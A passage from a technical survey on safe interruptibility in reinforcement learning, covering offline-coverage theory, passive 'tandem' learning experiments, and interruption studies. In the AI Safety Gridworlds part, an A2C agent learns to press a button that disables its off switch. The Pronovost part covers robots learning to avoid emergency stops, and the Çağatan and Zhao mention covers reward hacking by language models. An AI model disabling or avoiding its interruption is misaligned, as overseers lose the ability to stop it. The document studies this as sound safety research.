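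The subset contains half of the intermediate states if $\alpha$ is 1/4 and a quarter if $\alpha$ is 1/2. Either way, one eighth of the recorded moves from intermediate states lead to the rewarding state. All intermediate states have the same value, so the candidate functions don't show which ones belong to the subset. With so many states, the learner hardly ever sees the same one twice. The additional data on irrelevant states hide the relevant ones, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage.

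An interrupted agent cannot log states that no policy can reach, so the relevant result is Foster and colleagues' second one, which covers data that a mixture of policies could have produced. For such data, the number of samples must grow either polynomially with the number of states, or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the effective length of a run, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

### Whole runs instead of separate steps

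These two results concern datasets of separate transitions. An interrupted agent's log can also record which transitions followed one another. This would help a great deal in the hidden-subset task, because the learner could follow runs from the start and count how often action 2 ends in the rewarding state.

Whether complete runs help in general depends on what the learner can represent. Jia and colleagues prove that complete runs do not always help with evaluating a given policy. The candidates are again two functions, one of which is correct for that policy. The coverage ratio grows only like $H^3$, but any algorithm needs a number of runs that is exponential in $H$. The difficulty comes from states that have the same value under both candidates. The learner has no good way to tell these states apart, so it has to merge them, and the merged group's transitions are averages weighted by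 the data. In their example, the policy leaves a certain group by the third step, but the merged model tends to keep it there, among states that appear less and less often in the data.

*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) gives a positive result under the stronger assumption that the values of all policies are linear in the features. Given complete runs and a coverage ratio $C$ that holds for all policies, a polynomial number of runs is enough to find a nearly optimal policy, however many states there are. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm can do this with a reasonable amount of computation. Its bound on the number of runs grows like $C^4 H^7 d^4/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward. For an interrupted corridor, this bound is still exponential in the number of interruptible steps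 $L$, because $C^4$ is at least $(1-\theta)^{-4L}$, or about a trillion at $\theta = 0.5$ and $L = 10$.

The ratios in these guarantees cover every policy. Interrupted data might more plausibly cover only the best policy, if the agent mostly follows it and explores little. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, show that covering the best policy isn't enough, even with completeness and a coverage ratio of at most 2 for that policy. In their task, the first action leads through one of two large groups of states to one of two final choices, A or B. An optimal agent earns a reward of 1 at either. The learner can see from the data which action earns it at B, but at A the right action is one of two that the data never include. The learner should therefore head for B, but it cannot easily tell which first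 action leads there, because the groups are large and all their states have the same value.

The only other clue is a slightly higher immediate reward for the action that leads to B. Detecting a difference of $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples. Liu and colleagues conclude that a learner may know the optimal values quite accurately and still be unable to decide which policy is safe to use. One of the conditions under which they can guarantee success is a clear gap between the best and second-best actions.

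### Learners that keep collecting data

An interrupted agent usually keeps learning, and many of the obstacles above arise only if it can't collect more data. Fujimoto and colleagues' batch theorem applies to the buffer's current contents, so the first run past room 2 replaces the frozen entry with real experience. Wang and colleagues note that a polynomial number of samples is enough in their setting if the learner can run its current policy and use the observed returns as targets. Unreachable states no longer matter either, because the agent never sees them.

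Overestimates tend to correct themselves, because an agent that overestimates an untried action will try it and see the result. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, add the condition that the behaviour policy must be similar to the one being learned. Interruptions break this condition in the states where they occur. With ten interruptible steps at $\theta = 0.5$, an agent that overestimates the far end has to set out 1,024 times, on average, to reach it and correct the estimate. If it underestimates the far end, it may stop setting out, and then only exploration can provide the missing data.

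Xie and colleagues prove that an optimistic algorithm can learn efficiently by exploring deliberately, even without good initial data. This requires that the candidate functions are complete and that some data distribution has a low coverage ratio for all policies, but the algorithm doesn't need to know that distribution. In a corridor with one room per step and two actions, there is a distribution with a ratio of at most 2, so the corridor is an easy task.

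The guarantee assumes, however, that the agent can carry out the policies it chooses. A designer could meet this assumption by treating the interruptions as part of the environment, but the algorithm would then learn the interrupted task, in which the far end of the corridor hardly matters. If the algorithm is to learn the uninterrupted task instead, only one in 1,024 of its runs would go as planned.

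Learning can be hard even when nobody interrupts the agent. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) proves that an online learner may need exponentially many samples when only the optimal values are assumed to be linear in the features, even if the best action is better than the others by a fixed margin.

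## Do identical data and targets produce identical policies?

Two learners that train on the same transitions can end up with very different policies. If they also start from the same weights and train on the same batches in the same order, they remain identical. Otherwise the shared data fix only the values of the actions in the log, while a greedy policy also depends on the values of actions that are rare in the log or missing from it. Several research groups have tested this by giving one learner the data that another collected.

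### Learning from another agent's hops

Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. DDPG is an off-policy method for continuous actions in which one network picks the actions and another estimates their values. One agent collected the data. A second agent learned from that data and acted only during tests.

The experiments used three settings. In the final-buffer setting, the first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, and the second agent then learned from everything the first had stored. In the imitation setting, a trained expert collected a million transitions for the second agent. In the concurrent setting, the two agents trained side by side for a million steps from one shared buffer, which only the first agent filled.

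The second agent did much worse than the first in all three settings. The concurrent result is the most surprising, because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data, but the gap was large in all five trials. The second agent's value estimates diverged, while the first's were stable. Expert data didn't help either. The second agent overestimated the values of actions that the expert did not take, and soon came to prefer them.

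DDPG can learn from data it didn't collect if the task is small enough. Fujimoto and colleagues gave it 5,000 steps of random actions on two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, and it learned both. Random actions cover most of what can happen in such small tasks.

### The tandem experiment

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) made a stricter comparison in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two Double-DQN agents on identical batches in the same order. The two networks had the same architecture but different random starting weights. The active agent played the game and filled the buffer, while the passive agent made the same kind of updates but played only in tests. The setup is called "tandem" after the bicycle, on which only the front rider steers.

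They ran such pairs on 57 Atari games for 200 million steps each. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for its twin. The same happened with other agents and on simpler tasks.

After 100 million steps, the two greedy policies disagreed in more than 75% of the states in the replay buffer, on average across the games. The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent preferred, but their values for the other actions were less correlated. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

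A small error can ruin a policy. Suppose the agent in the four-room corridor can also move left, and an active agent has learned to move right but still picks a random direction 1% of the time. One in 200 of its moves from room 4 then goes left. Moving right there is worth 1, and moving left is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, because the agent has to come back. If a passive network estimates the value of moving right correctly but puts the value of moving left at 1.01, this error adds only 0.0002 to its mean squared error in that room. But its greedy policy turns back at the exit every time and never collects the reward. An active agent with the same wrong estimate would soon correct it by moving left.

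### The passive learner gets the active learner's targets

A passive Double-DQN normally computes its own targets. With $Q_P$ for its network and $\bar Q_P$ for its target network, the target is

$$r + \gamma\, \bar Q_P\bigl(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_P(s',a')\bigr)$$

In the decisive test, Ostrovski and colleagues replaced this with the active agent's target:

$$r + \gamma\, \bar Q_A\bigl(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\bigr)$$

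Both networks now received the same targets for the same transitions, and the active agent learned to play well from them. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but the performance gap shrank only a little, and the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. Pong was one of the easy games. It has only three actions, and in many of its states the choice has no lasting effect, so a policy can play well despite errors in the values.

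Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it. Even exact targets would therefore not be enough to correct an interrupted Q-learner's values, because they constrain those values only for the state-action pairs in the data.

Another test fits this explanation. The passive network learned to copy the active network's outputs for every action, including those the active agent had not taken, instead of learning from rewards. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games but not others. The passive learner therefore seems to have lacked mainly information about alternative actions in states it already had data on.

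### Identical weights and a fixed policy

The "forked" runs rule out one explanation for the tandem results, that training amplified the difference between the two networks' starting weights. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent for a while and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy learned from that play. The copy began with a good policy and with data from exactly that policy, but its performance still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games.

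They also froze the replay buffer, so that the copy trained on the last million transitions from before the fork. Performance fell more slowly but in much the same way. The frozen buffer came from a series of policies, so it probably contained more of the alternative actions than data from one fixed policy would.

Overestimates produced by the maximum in the Q-learning target could have caused the collapse, so Ostrovski and colleagues had the copy evaluate the frozen policy with Sarsa instead. In another version, the copy was trained by supervised regression on the frozen policy's returns, with no maximum and no bootstrapping. It learned to predict these returns accurately, but the greedy policy derived from its values collapsed as badly as before. A network with fresh weights also learned to predict the returns well, but its greedy policy never played better than chance.

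The deadly triad does not explain this, because removing bootstrapping made no difference to the outcome in the forked runs, whereas it stopped the values from growing in the two-state example of divergence. The data were also on-policy, which is the safe case for linear TD learning, but only for the old policy. The new greedy policy picks some actions that the old one rarely took. Ostrovski and colleagues argue that the data need to overlap with the behaviour of the policy that learning produces, which does not yet exist when training begins.

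### Variations on the data and the network

Ostrovski and colleagues also varied the data and the training procedure, mostly on four games.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| The active agent takes more random actions | The passive agent's score rises substantially relative to the active agent's |
| The game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one | No substantial effect |
| The passive agent has a larger replay buffer | Its performance declines later, but mostly still declines |
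| The passive agent makes more updates on the same data | Its performance gets worse |
| Both agents use a better optimiser | Both improve, and the gap stays about the same |
| 10–20% of the passive agent's data come from its own play | The gap shrinks substantially |
| Half of its data come from its own play | The gap closes |

The random repeats resemble interruptions, because both override the agent's choice. The repeats don't help, since they add no new actions to the data. An interruption adds only "stop" to the log, which still contains few examples of the other actions the agent has to compare.

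The benefit of a larger buffer may depend on how much larger it is. Agarwal and colleagues reported that standard off-policy methods can almost match an online agent if they train on another agent's entire training history, about 50 million steps. The same methods did poorly in a later benchmark on nine Atari games by Fujimoto and colleagues, who used 10 million transitions from a single, partly trained policy and who attribute the difference to the size and diversity of the earlier dataset.

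The evidence on network size is contradictory. On small control tasks, the gap shrinks as networks get wider and grows as they get deeper, according to the main text of the tandem study. An appendix describes the opposite trends for the same experiments.

Sharing layers had a clearer effect. The passive agent used the first few of the active network's five layers and trained only the rest. It played better the more layers it shared, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the final, linear layer. In the forked runs, training only the last layer also greatly reduced the collapse, while every other split was almost as bad as training the whole network. A learner with good fixed features therefore seems much safer than one that learns its features passively. But an interrupted agent would usually lack such features, because it learns them from the same interrupted data.

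### From passive to interrupted learners

The tandem study shows that correct targets for the visited pairs don't guarantee a good policy. But it changes the learner and holds the data fixed, whereas interruptions change only the data, so we can't use its results to estimate how much damage a given interruption probability does.

An interrupted agent is between the active and the passive one. Where nobody interrupts it, it acts on its own estimates and can find out that they are wrong. In room 2 of the corridor at $\theta = 0.9$, its own choice takes effect only one time in ten. If a supervisor imposed the same action there every time, the agent would be a passive learner in that room, because its estimates would not affect the data.

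The agent at $\theta = 0.9$ differs from a passive learner that generates 10% of its own data. The passive learner generates that data by playing without interference, and it also has plenty of data from an active agent that gets far into the game. The interrupted agent has little data of any kind from beyond room 2, but those data follow its own choices, so it can correct its mistakes in those rooms, though slowly. The percentages from the tandem runs could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic for interruptions.

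### Later replications

Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, repeated the tandem experiment on 55 Atari games but gave the passive agent a 10% chance of playing each episode. Both agents trained on the same batches from the combined data, and the passive agent still did clearly worse. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the passive agent improves a lot when it generates 10–20% of the training data, because the gap can shrink substantially and still be large. But it suggests that generating a small share of the data doesn't reliably close the gap.

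Lin and colleagues focused mainly on groups of ten agents that share their data. Each member generates a tenth of the data, and on most of the games it plays worse than an agent that trains alone on the same amount. With larger buffers, this gap narrowed on two simulated robots but not consistently on a third, and the gap largely remained in the four Atari games they tested. Still, members of a group did better than the passive agent in a pair, although their data came from a wider mix of policies. Lin and colleagues think the broader coverage probably helped.

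A tandem agent can still do worse than an active one when it learns a model of its environment, even though the model lets it simulate actions that the data lack. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, compared the two kinds of agent using DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy entirely inside that model. Across 31 tasks, tandem agents commonly did worse. In a small maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its route had a median of 650 visits in the data, compared with 37 for the tandem agent's route, which led into parts of the maze that the model had learned poorly.

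Chen and colleagues then gave the tandem agent the active agent's model at every training step. The gap almost disappeared on one hopping task but stayed large on a four-legged robot, so errors in the model were only part of the cause.

Passive learning did succeed in some of their experiments. On a simplified version of Space Invaders, an agent that learned from the active agent's complete buffer solved the task without any data of its own, and learned faster than the active agent. When the data came from an agent that sought out unfamiliar states instead of reward, agents that learned from the complete buffer generally did better than the agent that had collected it. Such data were less useful on hard tasks, where much of the exploration had nothing to do with the goal. Passive learning can therefore work if the data cover enough of the relevant alternatives.

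### Wrong choices on familiar states, or drift to new ones?

A passive agent could fail because it chooses badly in states that the data cover, or because small mistakes carry it into states missing from the data. Ostrovski et al. and Chen et al. both describe the second process, in which each mistake leads to less familiar states and makes further mistakes more likely.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, find that drift is often the main limit for methods designed to learn from fixed data. The policies these methods learn are often close to optimal in states like those in the dataset but do badly in the new states they reach when tested. In the tandem runs, however, the two agents disagreed in most states in the buffer itself, so drift can't be the whole explanation there. The methods Park and colleagues studied avoid relying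 on the values of unseen actions when they learn, and most keep the policy close to the actions in the data. These restrictions may have removed the bad choices in familiar states but not the drift.

A related gap appears in language models that learn from human preferences. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) modelled one experiment on the tandem study. They saved every response that a model generated and learned from during online training. Training a second copy on these data, from the same starting point and in the same order, reproduces the original run apart from small numerical differences. A little shuffling did no harm, but when they shuffled the data thoroughly, the copy did barely better than a model trained on an ordinary fixed dataset. Chat Arena, one of the four datasets, was a likely exception,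 with results much closer to those of online training.

Tang and colleagues used no value function, so their result is further evidence that a learner can fail on good data without bootstrapping. But they changed the order of the data, which the tandem study kept the same, so the cause may be different. They also found that larger models did not close the general gap between online training and training on fixed data.

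### Do newer networks close the gap?

Many recent value networks use layer normalisation, which limits how large an estimate can get. Ignoring any learned rescaling, normalisation gives a vector of $k$ activations a length of at most $\sqrt{k}$. If the final layer computes the value from this vector with weights $w$, then

$$|Q(s,a)| \le \sqrt{k}\,\|w\|$$

The limit also holds for actions that never occur in the data, so *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) recommends the technique to counter extreme overestimation. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the technique made training on fixed data much more stable for two simulated robots. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) analyses how normalisation stabilises off-policy TD learning, and advises adding a weight penalty only where normalisation alone is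 not enough.

Limiting the size of the estimates does not ensure that they are in the right order. In the corridor, the passive agent failed because of an estimate of 1.01 that should have been 0.81. The limit from normalisation would not have ruled out this error, because with 256 activations and weights of length 1 it allows estimates up to 16.

Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, measured these remaining errors in an agent that was learning to make a simulated dog walk from data it collected itself. The agent had a regularised network and used the lower of two value estimates, both common defences against overestimation. The network's error was larger on a held-out 5% of the transitions than on the training data, and larger still when they reset the simulator to the same states and tried the current policy's actions. The defences prevented the values from exploding, but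 the estimates for the agent's preferred actions were still unreliable, and more updates per new transition increased the overestimation.

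## What happened when learners were interrupted in experiments?

Unlike the tandem experiments, several studies interrupted the learner itself. If the interruption changed the targets, a learner that learns to avoid the interruption is only fitting those targets. If it changed only which states the learner visited, any difference in the learned values comes from the data. Most of the experiments changed both the targets and the visited states.

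### A cart that must not go too far right

Möhn's *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* uses cart-pole, a standard task in which the learner keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. Each step with the pole up earns a reward of 1. In the interrupted version, whenever the cart is more than 1.0 units to the right of the centre, the software stops the learner, gives a reward of 0 and starts a new episode. The learners compute values as a weighted sum of cosine waves that span the whole range of positions, so an update at one position changes the values at nearly all the others.

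Möhn first reported in the notebook that interruptions made Sarsa(λ) spend four to six times as many steps on the left, and Q-learning two to three times, but later withdrew these conclusions because repeated runs disagreed. Möhn measured the base-2 logarithm of steps on the right divided by steps on the left, so −1 means twice as many on the left. With interruptions, the figure for Q-learning went from 0.19 to −1.58 in one run but from −1.07 to 0.70 in another. Of the five runs listed, Q-learning moved left in four and Sarsa(λ) in three. If interruptions had no effect and each direction were equally likely, at least four of five runs would move left 19% of the time.

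Möhn collected ten times as much data for a second notebook. Each learner went through at least 156 rounds of training in each version of the task. Every round started from scratch and had 200 episodes of at most 500 steps.

| Learner | Mean position, uninterrupted | Mean position, interrupted | Standard deviation, uninterrupted | Standard deviation, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 | 0.485 | 0.394 |
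| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 | −0.116 | 0.450 | 0.374 |

Interrupted episodes have no steps after the cart passes 1.0, so to make the records comparable, Möhn masked every step of an uninterrupted episode after that point, even if the cart came back. This removes mostly steps on the right, so Möhn expected the uninterrupted means to lie slightly to the left. The masking affected only the measurement, so the uninterrupted learners had still trained on the masked steps and learned from states that the interrupted ones never saw.

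The means moved left by 0.087 for Q-learning and 0.060 for Sarsa(λ), less than a fifth of the standard deviation in both cases. The larger shift for Q-learning is the reverse of what the tabular theory predicts, but Möhn does not conclude that interruptions affect Q-learning more than Sarsa. Möhn ends with a list of open questions, including whether masking makes the baseline good enough, and why the distribution of positions under Q-learning stayed fairly stable for six million steps and then started to change again. Möhn includes programming errors among the possible answers.

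The experiment also does not test Orseau and Armstrong's theorem. In the theorem, an interruption replaces the agent's action and the task continues, but here it ends the episode, and the cart loses any reward it could still have earned. The target for a push that takes the cart past 1.0 therefore includes no later reward, so even a tabular Q-learner would learn to avoid that push. The interruption takes effect every time, so the learner gets no experience beyond 1.0. Exploration also stays at 10% instead of fading. Both learners used λ = 0.9, which passes each error back to earlier steps. Unless the method stops this after an exploratory action, the targets partly depend on the agent's later actions.

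Position is also a poor measure of safe interruptibility. A cart that balances its pole for 500 steps at −0.16 gets the same reward as one that does so at −0.07. Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility by comparing rewards, so both carts could satisfy their definition. Möhn planned to repeat the experiment with a substitute policy, a rising interruption probability and falling exploration, which would have been much closer to the theorem's conditions.

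### A button that disables the off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small warehouse environment in which the agent must walk through a corridor to reach a goal. One tile in the corridor interrupts the agent half the time, holding it there until the episode ends at step 100. The agent loses 1 point every step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Pressing a button off the direct route disables the interruption but adds about 4 steps.

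If the direct route takes $k$ steps, an agent that presses the button earns about $46-k$. An agent that ignores it earns $50-k$ half the time and −100 otherwise, an average of $-25-k/2$. An agent should therefore press the button if it counts interruptions as part of its future, but not if it learns the values of the uninterrupted task, where the detour gains nothing and reduces the return by 4 points.

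Leike and colleagues trained two deep learners for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an extended version of the deep Q-network, did not. Both used small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, so the Rainbow result shows that an off-policy target can also prevent this kind of avoidance when values are estimated by a network instead of stored in a table.

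Keeping Rainbow's targets correct required two precautions. The first was to log the action the agent was forced to take instead of the one it chose. When the interruption takes effect, the agent may try to go left but be forced up, into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow updated the value of going up. Otherwise the interruptions would have lowered the value of going left, just as the wrong log entries lowered the value of carrying boxes in the warehouse.

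The second precaution concerned the length of the target. Rainbow normally adds up several rewards before it bootstraps. With three steps, for example, the target is

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 \max_a Q(s_{t+3},a)$$

In a three-step target, the second and third rewards and the state $s_{t+3}$ depend on the actions the agent executed, including forced ones. This makes the target partly on-policy, so Leike and colleagues bootstrapped after one step. They mention that with three steps their agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky in the environment that Langlois and Everitt later adapted. However, in van Hasselt and colleagues' Atari runs, Q-learning was much less stable when it bootstrapped after one step than after ten.

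The interruptions considerably changed which states the agent visited. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the tile is halfway along it, an agent that ignores the button spends about 95 steps of each interrupted episode on that tile, and those steps make up about 86% of all its data. Rainbow still learned well, perhaps because the task was easy in other respects. Half of the attempts still got through, for a coverage ratio of only 2, and the replay buffer sampled transitions with large errors more often than repeats of the forced move.

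However, the experiment does not show whether Rainbow's values were the same as they would have been without interruptions, because Leike and colleagues report no uninterrupted Rainbow run on this task. They also trained each agent from 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. If poor coverage ruined a few Rainbow runs, those runs could be among the ones dropped.

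Langlois and Everitt ran tabular learners on the same task for 100 million steps, with 15 runs per method. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, whose targets leave out the interruptions, did not learn to press the button, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did. Towards the end of training, though, the average probability of pressing the button rose for Virtual Sarsa, and individual runs switched back and forth between pressing it and not pressing it. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to their fixed learning rate. The convergence theorem requires learning rates that shrink, so even a tabular learner can depart from the guaranteed result when its rate is fixed.

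Leaving the button alone is also weak evidence about what an agent has learned. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the task without training them on it. One model scored well on the hidden safety measure because it misidentified the interruption tile as an object it could collect.

### Termination and truncation

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots that a supervisor can halt with an emergency stop. Unlike Orseau and Armstrong, they want the robot to learn from the stops and avoid them. They fine-tune an existing policy with a reward of −1 for each stop and a second term that keeps the policy close to the original. The supervisor ends the episode only after the robot has carried out its own action and arrived in the next state $s'$.

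The software can record this ending in two ways. Termination means that the task is over and nothing of value can follow. Truncation means that only the recording has ended, so the learner still adds its estimate for $s'$. With $e = 1$ for a stop and $V(s')$ for the estimated value of the next state, the targets for the stopped transition are

$$\text{termination:}\quad -e \qquad\qquad \text{truncation:}\quad -e + \gamma V(s')$$

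Pronovost and colleagues tested the effect of termination alone. They fine-tuned a policy for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, and set the reward for stops to zero. Although nothing in the reward now favoured a change, the policy learned to avoid the stops, and its landing success collapsed. A terminated episode yields no further reward, including the small terms that the method adds at each step, so a stop acts as a penalty even when its own reward is zero.

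Ending an episode early when the agent is interrupted works as a penalty only if the agent expects positive value from the rest of the episode. If each step gives a negative reward and the goal is far away, ending early spares the agent those negative rewards, and the agent may learn to seek interruptions.

The effect can be large in the four-room corridor. Suppose the supervisor now lets the agent move from room 2 to room 3 and then, nine times out of ten, ends the run. If the learner treats the interruption as termination, the average target for that move is $0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.081$, and the value of moving right from room 1 falls to 0.073. If it treats the interruption as truncation, the targets are 0.81 and 0.729, as in the uninterrupted task, once the later estimates are correct. Both learners take the maximum over next actions, so knowing that a method is Q-learning isn't enough to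 tell whether interruptions affect its targets.

Truncation corrects the formula for the target, but the learner still lacks experience of what follows the interruption. In 100 such runs, the learner uses its estimate for room 3 in 100 targets but updates that estimate in only 10 runs. This is the kind of imbalance that made the two-state learner diverge. If the supervisor ended every run there, the target would be 0.9 times a guess that is never updated. Treating the interruption as termination avoids relying on the estimate, but it makes the target wrong.

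### False stops

Another experiment by Pronovost and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the visited states. They added false stops, which happened at random even when the spacecraft was flying well, and recorded all stops as truncations. They measured how often the policy landed successfully with no supervisor present. The two middle columns below are calculated from the stopping probability for a flight of typical length that gives no cause for a real stop.

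| Chance of a false stop per flight | Flights that get halfway | Flights that reach the end | Landing success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 20% | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 10% | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 22% | 5% | 0.85 |
| 0.98 | 14% | 2% | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 1% | 0.61 |

According to Pronovost and colleagues, the decline happened because the false stops removed later states from the data. Missing necessary stops did little damage. Success was still 0.95 when the supervisor missed 99% of them.

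The result suggests that a learner with shared parameters can tolerate a good deal of missing data, but performs worse once very few flights reach the ground. But each false stop also carried the reward of −1. If a typical flight lasts 300 steps, a 99% chance of a false stop per flight means about 1.5% per step, or an average penalty of 0.015 for every step in the air. Longer flights then incur a larger average penalty, whatever the policy does. The decline could come from this penalty, from the missing states or from both. The original policy, which the designers had trained on demonstrations of complete flights, probably also helped the learner near the ground, and an agent that starts from random weights would not have that help.

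### Overrides after training

Interruptions can also harm a policy that is no longer learning. Conrad and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone that had to cross a 20-metre square among ten moving aircraft. The drone detects the other aircraft only intermittently, so its policy uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. During an override, the network keeps updating this memory, but with observations that result from someone else's steering.

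Each flight ran twice under the same conditions, once undisturbed and once with an override of one or two seconds. With the standard recurrent policy, in 15% of pairs the interrupted drone collided after the handback and the undisturbed one did not. Three redesigned networks, which receive a signal that an override has taken place and process it separately from the traffic data, reduced this to between 4% and 6%. The best of them cut these collisions by 74%. These figures include only collisions that occurred in the interrupted flight alone, and leave out any that an override prevented, so they do not show the net change in collisions.

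Besides moving the drone, the override altered its memory, which also did harm. When Conrad and colleagues put the memory from an interrupted flight into an undisturbed one, without changing the drone's position, the collision rate rose by 4.6%. Clearing the memory when the override ended made matters worse, because it also discarded useful information about the traffic. One override of 20 steps caused more failed missions than four separate overrides of 5 steps each.

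These tests show that an override can leave a policy in a situation it handles badly, but they don't show how interruptions affect learning, because no value estimate changed during them. Both the standard network and the redesigned ones had been trained with overrides, which occurred in half of the episodes by the later part of training. The training method left the overridden steps out of the direct adjustment to the policy, but still fitted its value estimates to returns that included them. The 74% therefore measures the benefit of a better memory design among policies that had all been trained with overrides.

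### The missing control

| Experiment | Did the interruption change the targets? | Did it change the states used for training? | Shared parameters? | Comparison with the same learner trained without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möhn, Q-learning | Yes, it ended the episode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leike and colleagues, Rainbow | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Langlois and Everitt, tabular Q-learning | No | Yes | No | No |
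| Pronovost and colleagues, termination with zero reward | Yes, it ended the episode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pronovost and colleagues, false stops | Yes, through the penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no false stops |
| Conrad and colleagues, drone | Yes, in the value estimates | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these experiments meets all three conditions of keeping the targets exactly off-policy, using shared parameters and varying only the interruptions. Rainbow on the off-switch task comes closest, and a few changes would make it meet all three. The experimenter would remove the button, so that the agent can't open the way to the far side itself, and add a choice that matters on the far side, such as two exits with different rewards. The learner would keep its one-step targets and log the executed actions. Any stop that ends an episode would count as a truncation and carry no reward of its own.

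The experimenter would then train the same network at interruption probabilities such as 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, with the same number of updates, and test every policy with the interruptions switched off. Some tests should start beyond the interruption tile, because a policy that never gets that far on its own would otherwise go untested there. The experimenter should also compare the learned values with the rewards the agent could earn, since two policies may take the same route even if one has badly wrong values. A tabular learner trained the same way would serve as a check. If its values still depended on the interruption probability after enough visits to every state and action, something other than the visited states would be affecting the result.

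One more comparison would show whether any damage comes from too little data from the far side or too much from the near side. At an interruption probability of 0.9, 10,000 attempts yield about 1,000 passages to the far side. An uninterrupted learner given 1,000 attempts would have about as much experience of the far side but far less of the near side. If both learn equally poor values for the far side, the cause is probably a shortage of data. If the interrupted learner does worse, the extra near-side data are probably pulling the shared parameters away from good values for the far side.

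Such a test would need many runs. Möhn's results changed direction from one run to the next, and the success rate of 0.61 in the false-stop experiment has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.17. Narrowing that interval to ±0.05 would take about twelve times as many runs. Pronovost and colleagues typically used five to ten runs per setting.

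## Can reweighting or extra data undo the effect of interruptions?

A designer who has to interrupt an agent can still try to correct for the effect on the data. The designer can weight some transitions more heavily than others, so that the data resemble those of an uninterrupted agent, or collect the experience that the interruptions prevented.

### Correcting actions and correcting states

The simplest weight is the importance ratio. It divides the probability that the policy being learned would take the recorded action by the probability that the behaviour policy $b$ took it:

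$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}$$

In room 2 of the corridor at $\theta = 0.9$, the base policy always moves right, but the interrupted agent does so only one time in ten. The ratio is therefore 10 for moving right and 0 for stopping. Out of 100 runs, the ten moves right count as 100 and the 90 stops count as 0, so the reweighted actions in room 2 match the base policy. In rooms 3 and 4 nobody interrupts the agent, so the ratio is 1 and the ten visits to each room still count as ten. The four rooms therefore have the same shares of the data as before reweighting.

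Sutton, Mahmood and White prove the general version in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*. Multiplying each TD update by $\rho$ gives the correct transition matrix $P$, but $D$ still holds the share of time the behaviour policy spends in each state. In the two yards, $\rho$ is 2 for continuing down the corridor to A and 1 for carrying a box once there, and the estimate for carrying stays at 0.54.

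Multiplying together all the ratios since the start of the run corrects the states too. Each visit to room 3 or 4 then has a weight of 10, and all four rooms count equally. Each attempt to carry in yard A has a weight of 2, so the estimate becomes

$$\frac{2 \times 35}{2 \times 35 + 30} = 0.70$$

and the robot carries again. The price in this example is small, since the 65 weighted attempts are worth about as much as 59 unweighted ones. The weights only restore the old compromise between the yards, however.

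Dropping the interrupted runs makes only half of this correction, because it gives them a weight of zero but doesn't count the surviving runs to yard A twice. The interrupted trips never reached the yard, so deleting them leaves 35 attempts in A and 30 in B, and the estimate remains 0.54. This is one way the bias that Orseau and Armstrong warn of in a footnote can remain after the deletion. If the interruption depends on how a step turned out, deleting runs also distorts the targets, as in the LessWrong example.

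### Estimating the state ratio

Products of ratios become unreliable in long runs. Suppose a robot passes through ten rooms, and each time it tries to leave one, a supervisor has a 50% chance of holding it there for one step. The base policy never waits, so a single forced wait sets the product to zero. Only one run in 1,024 has no waits, and that run has a weight of 1,024. Yet on average the robot spends twice as long in every room, so each room's share of the data is the same as it would be without the supervisor.

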